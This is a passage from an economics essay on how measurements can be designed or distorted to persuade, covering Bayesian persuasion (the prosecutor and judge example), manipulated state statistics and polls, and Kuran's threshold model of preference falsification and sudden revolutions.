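The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty. Her convictions are rational because a defendant whose result points to guilt has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. But the investigation is useless to her, since she reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases and would do equally well by acquitting everyone.

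Her beliefs have to average out to the 30% she started with, which limits what the prosecutor can gain. If p is the share of defendants who are guilty and t is how likely guilt must be before she convicts, with p below t, then:

highest possible share of convictions = p / t

When t is 0.5, the limit is 60%. If she demanded 90% certainty, the limit would fall to 33%. A government that wants approval for a doubtful policy could design an evaluation in the same way, and citizens could protect themselves by asking for stronger evidence.

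Outside evidence would help the judge too. Suppose she can order an independent test that is right 80% of the time, and the prosecutor doesn't change his investigation. She uses it on the 60 defendants he has implicated and convicts 30, of whom 24 are guilty. She gets 88 verdicts right instead of 70. Even an imperfect test is enough to change her mind because the prosecutor's evidence left her evenly balanced between convicting and acquitting these defendants.

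The model requires both sides to start with the same beliefs, the observer to know how the measure works, and the designer not to distort or hide the result. Kamenica (2019) reports that the designer can be allowed to withhold results without changing the outcome, as long as the designer publicly chooses how much to find out and anything revealed can be verified. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the designer could not gain more in any other communication game with the same preferences and starting beliefs, so a government cannot gain more by lying to observers who reason perfectly than by designing the measure well.

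The gain also depends on what observers have to decide. The prosecutor exploits a yes-or-no verdict by raising the judge's belief in guilt just enough to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this with a lobbyist who funds a study for a politician who can choose any policy on a scale. In their example, the lobbyist should pay for a fully revealing study if the policy he wants moves more than half as much as the best policy does, and for no study if it moves less. They note that real industry-funded studies seem to favour the industry, which the example doesn't predict. They suggest that readers may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort results afterwards, or that the real incentives may differ from those in the example.

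China's new youth unemployment rate matches the model's assumptions reasonably well. The statistics bureau explained the new definition and then published bad news under it. We don't know what people concluded from the rate, so the case can't test the model's prediction. The case of Russia's state pollster clearly doesn't match the assumptions. The pollster got a higher trust rating for Putin by changing the question, and many headlines simply repeated it. The pollster later stopped publishing the lower rating. Real designers can hide results, and real observers often don't notice the design, so a government may gain more than the model allows.

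### How apparent support can collapse

In all of these models, observers can learn something from the measure. In Kuran's model of preference falsification, by contrast, they may learn almost nothing from public support about how secure a government is. The model relies on thresholds. Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group she would have to see join before she did. In Kuran's version, the people who hate the government most tend to speak up first, because they find it hardest to hide their views.

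This example has three groups of ten people. Each number below is how many others must openly oppose the government before that person does, and a person with a 10 never will. The teaching site Living Economics calls such a list, sorted in ascending order, a threshold sequence. Everyone dislikes the government except the members of the loyal group.

| Group | Thresholds | Open opponents now | Open opponents after one person's threshold drops to 0 |
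|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Explosive | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Stuck | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 2 |

At first all three groups show unanimous support. Then a woman in the explosive group with a threshold of 1 loses her temper over a price rise and protests alone. The other person with a threshold of 1 joins her, and the two of them bring in the person with a threshold of 2. Each new protester brings in another until all ten are in the street. In the stuck group the same outburst ends with two protesters, because nobody else there will join when only two people are protesting.

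The ruler can't predict this. He sees ten supporters in each group, and his spies can't learn much from the members because they don't know each other's thresholds. A perfect list experiment would distinguish the loyal group from the others, but it would show the same universal dislike in the explosive group and the stuck one, which differ by one point in one person's threshold. This is why Granovetter warns against inferring people's dispositions from what a crowd does.

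A well-meant reform can set off mass protest. If the government eases repression and every threshold in the stuck group falls by one, two people protest immediately, and the total then grows to four, six, eight and finally all ten. Kuran thinks something like this happened in Iran, where the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed civilians tried in military courts to have open trials, partly to avoid seeming to give in to US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign.

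The model predicts that a revolution will surprise its own leaders as well as the government. Russia in 1917 fits this prediction. Early that year Lenin, speaking in Switzerland, said he expected his generation to die before the revolution came. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador reported disorders but "nothing serious". According to Kuran, the crowd formed partly by coincidence, because food queues, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and a Women's Day march were in the streets at the same time. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the same explanation to Eastern Europe in 1989 and argues that people who hid their hostility to their governments misled even themselves.

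These are favourable cases, because Kuran set out to explain revolutions that had surprised everyone. Nobody measured thresholds beforehand, so the model can account for both a sudden revolt and decades of calm. It leaves out much of real politics, including compromise between more than two sides. The ten-person version also gives everyone equal weight, whereas Kuran gives a soldier in the capital more weight than a remote peasant. Support that looks unanimous isn't always false, and the Russian list experiments found little sign of hidden hostility to Putin beyond the method's own error. But the model does show that public support alone isn't enough to tell whether a population is loyal or could suddenly revolt.

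The new rulers have the same problem. The last person in the explosive group joined only because nine others had, and she might leave just as easily. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary governments so often persecute people who marched for them.

### What the models leave out

In each model, the truth exists independently of the attempt to distort its measurement. Managers have an ability, defendants are guilty or innocent, and people have private opinions. Kuran describes how leaders such as Khomeini changed what people wanted, but his model takes private preferences as given. None of the models covers an actor that changes the truth being measured. If the owner of a news feed turned people against a tax and a pollster then interviewed them, the poll would get the best possible score under the formula for muddled information.

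The models also assume that observers already understand how the manipulator behaves. In practice, observers have to learn this, usually from a benchmark that arrives late. Suppose they correct each year's figure by subtracting the previous year's bias. If the bias is always three points, they are right from the second year on. If it alternates each year between three points too high and three points too low, their corrected figures are off by six points, compared with three if they had made no correction.

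An actor that adapts faster than observers learn can keep them in this position. In the 2025 experiments with AI-written tweets, a few hours of fine-tuning defeated a commercial detector. Investigators are much slower. New York's attorney general published her count of the fake net neutrality comments more than three years after the FCC's vote.
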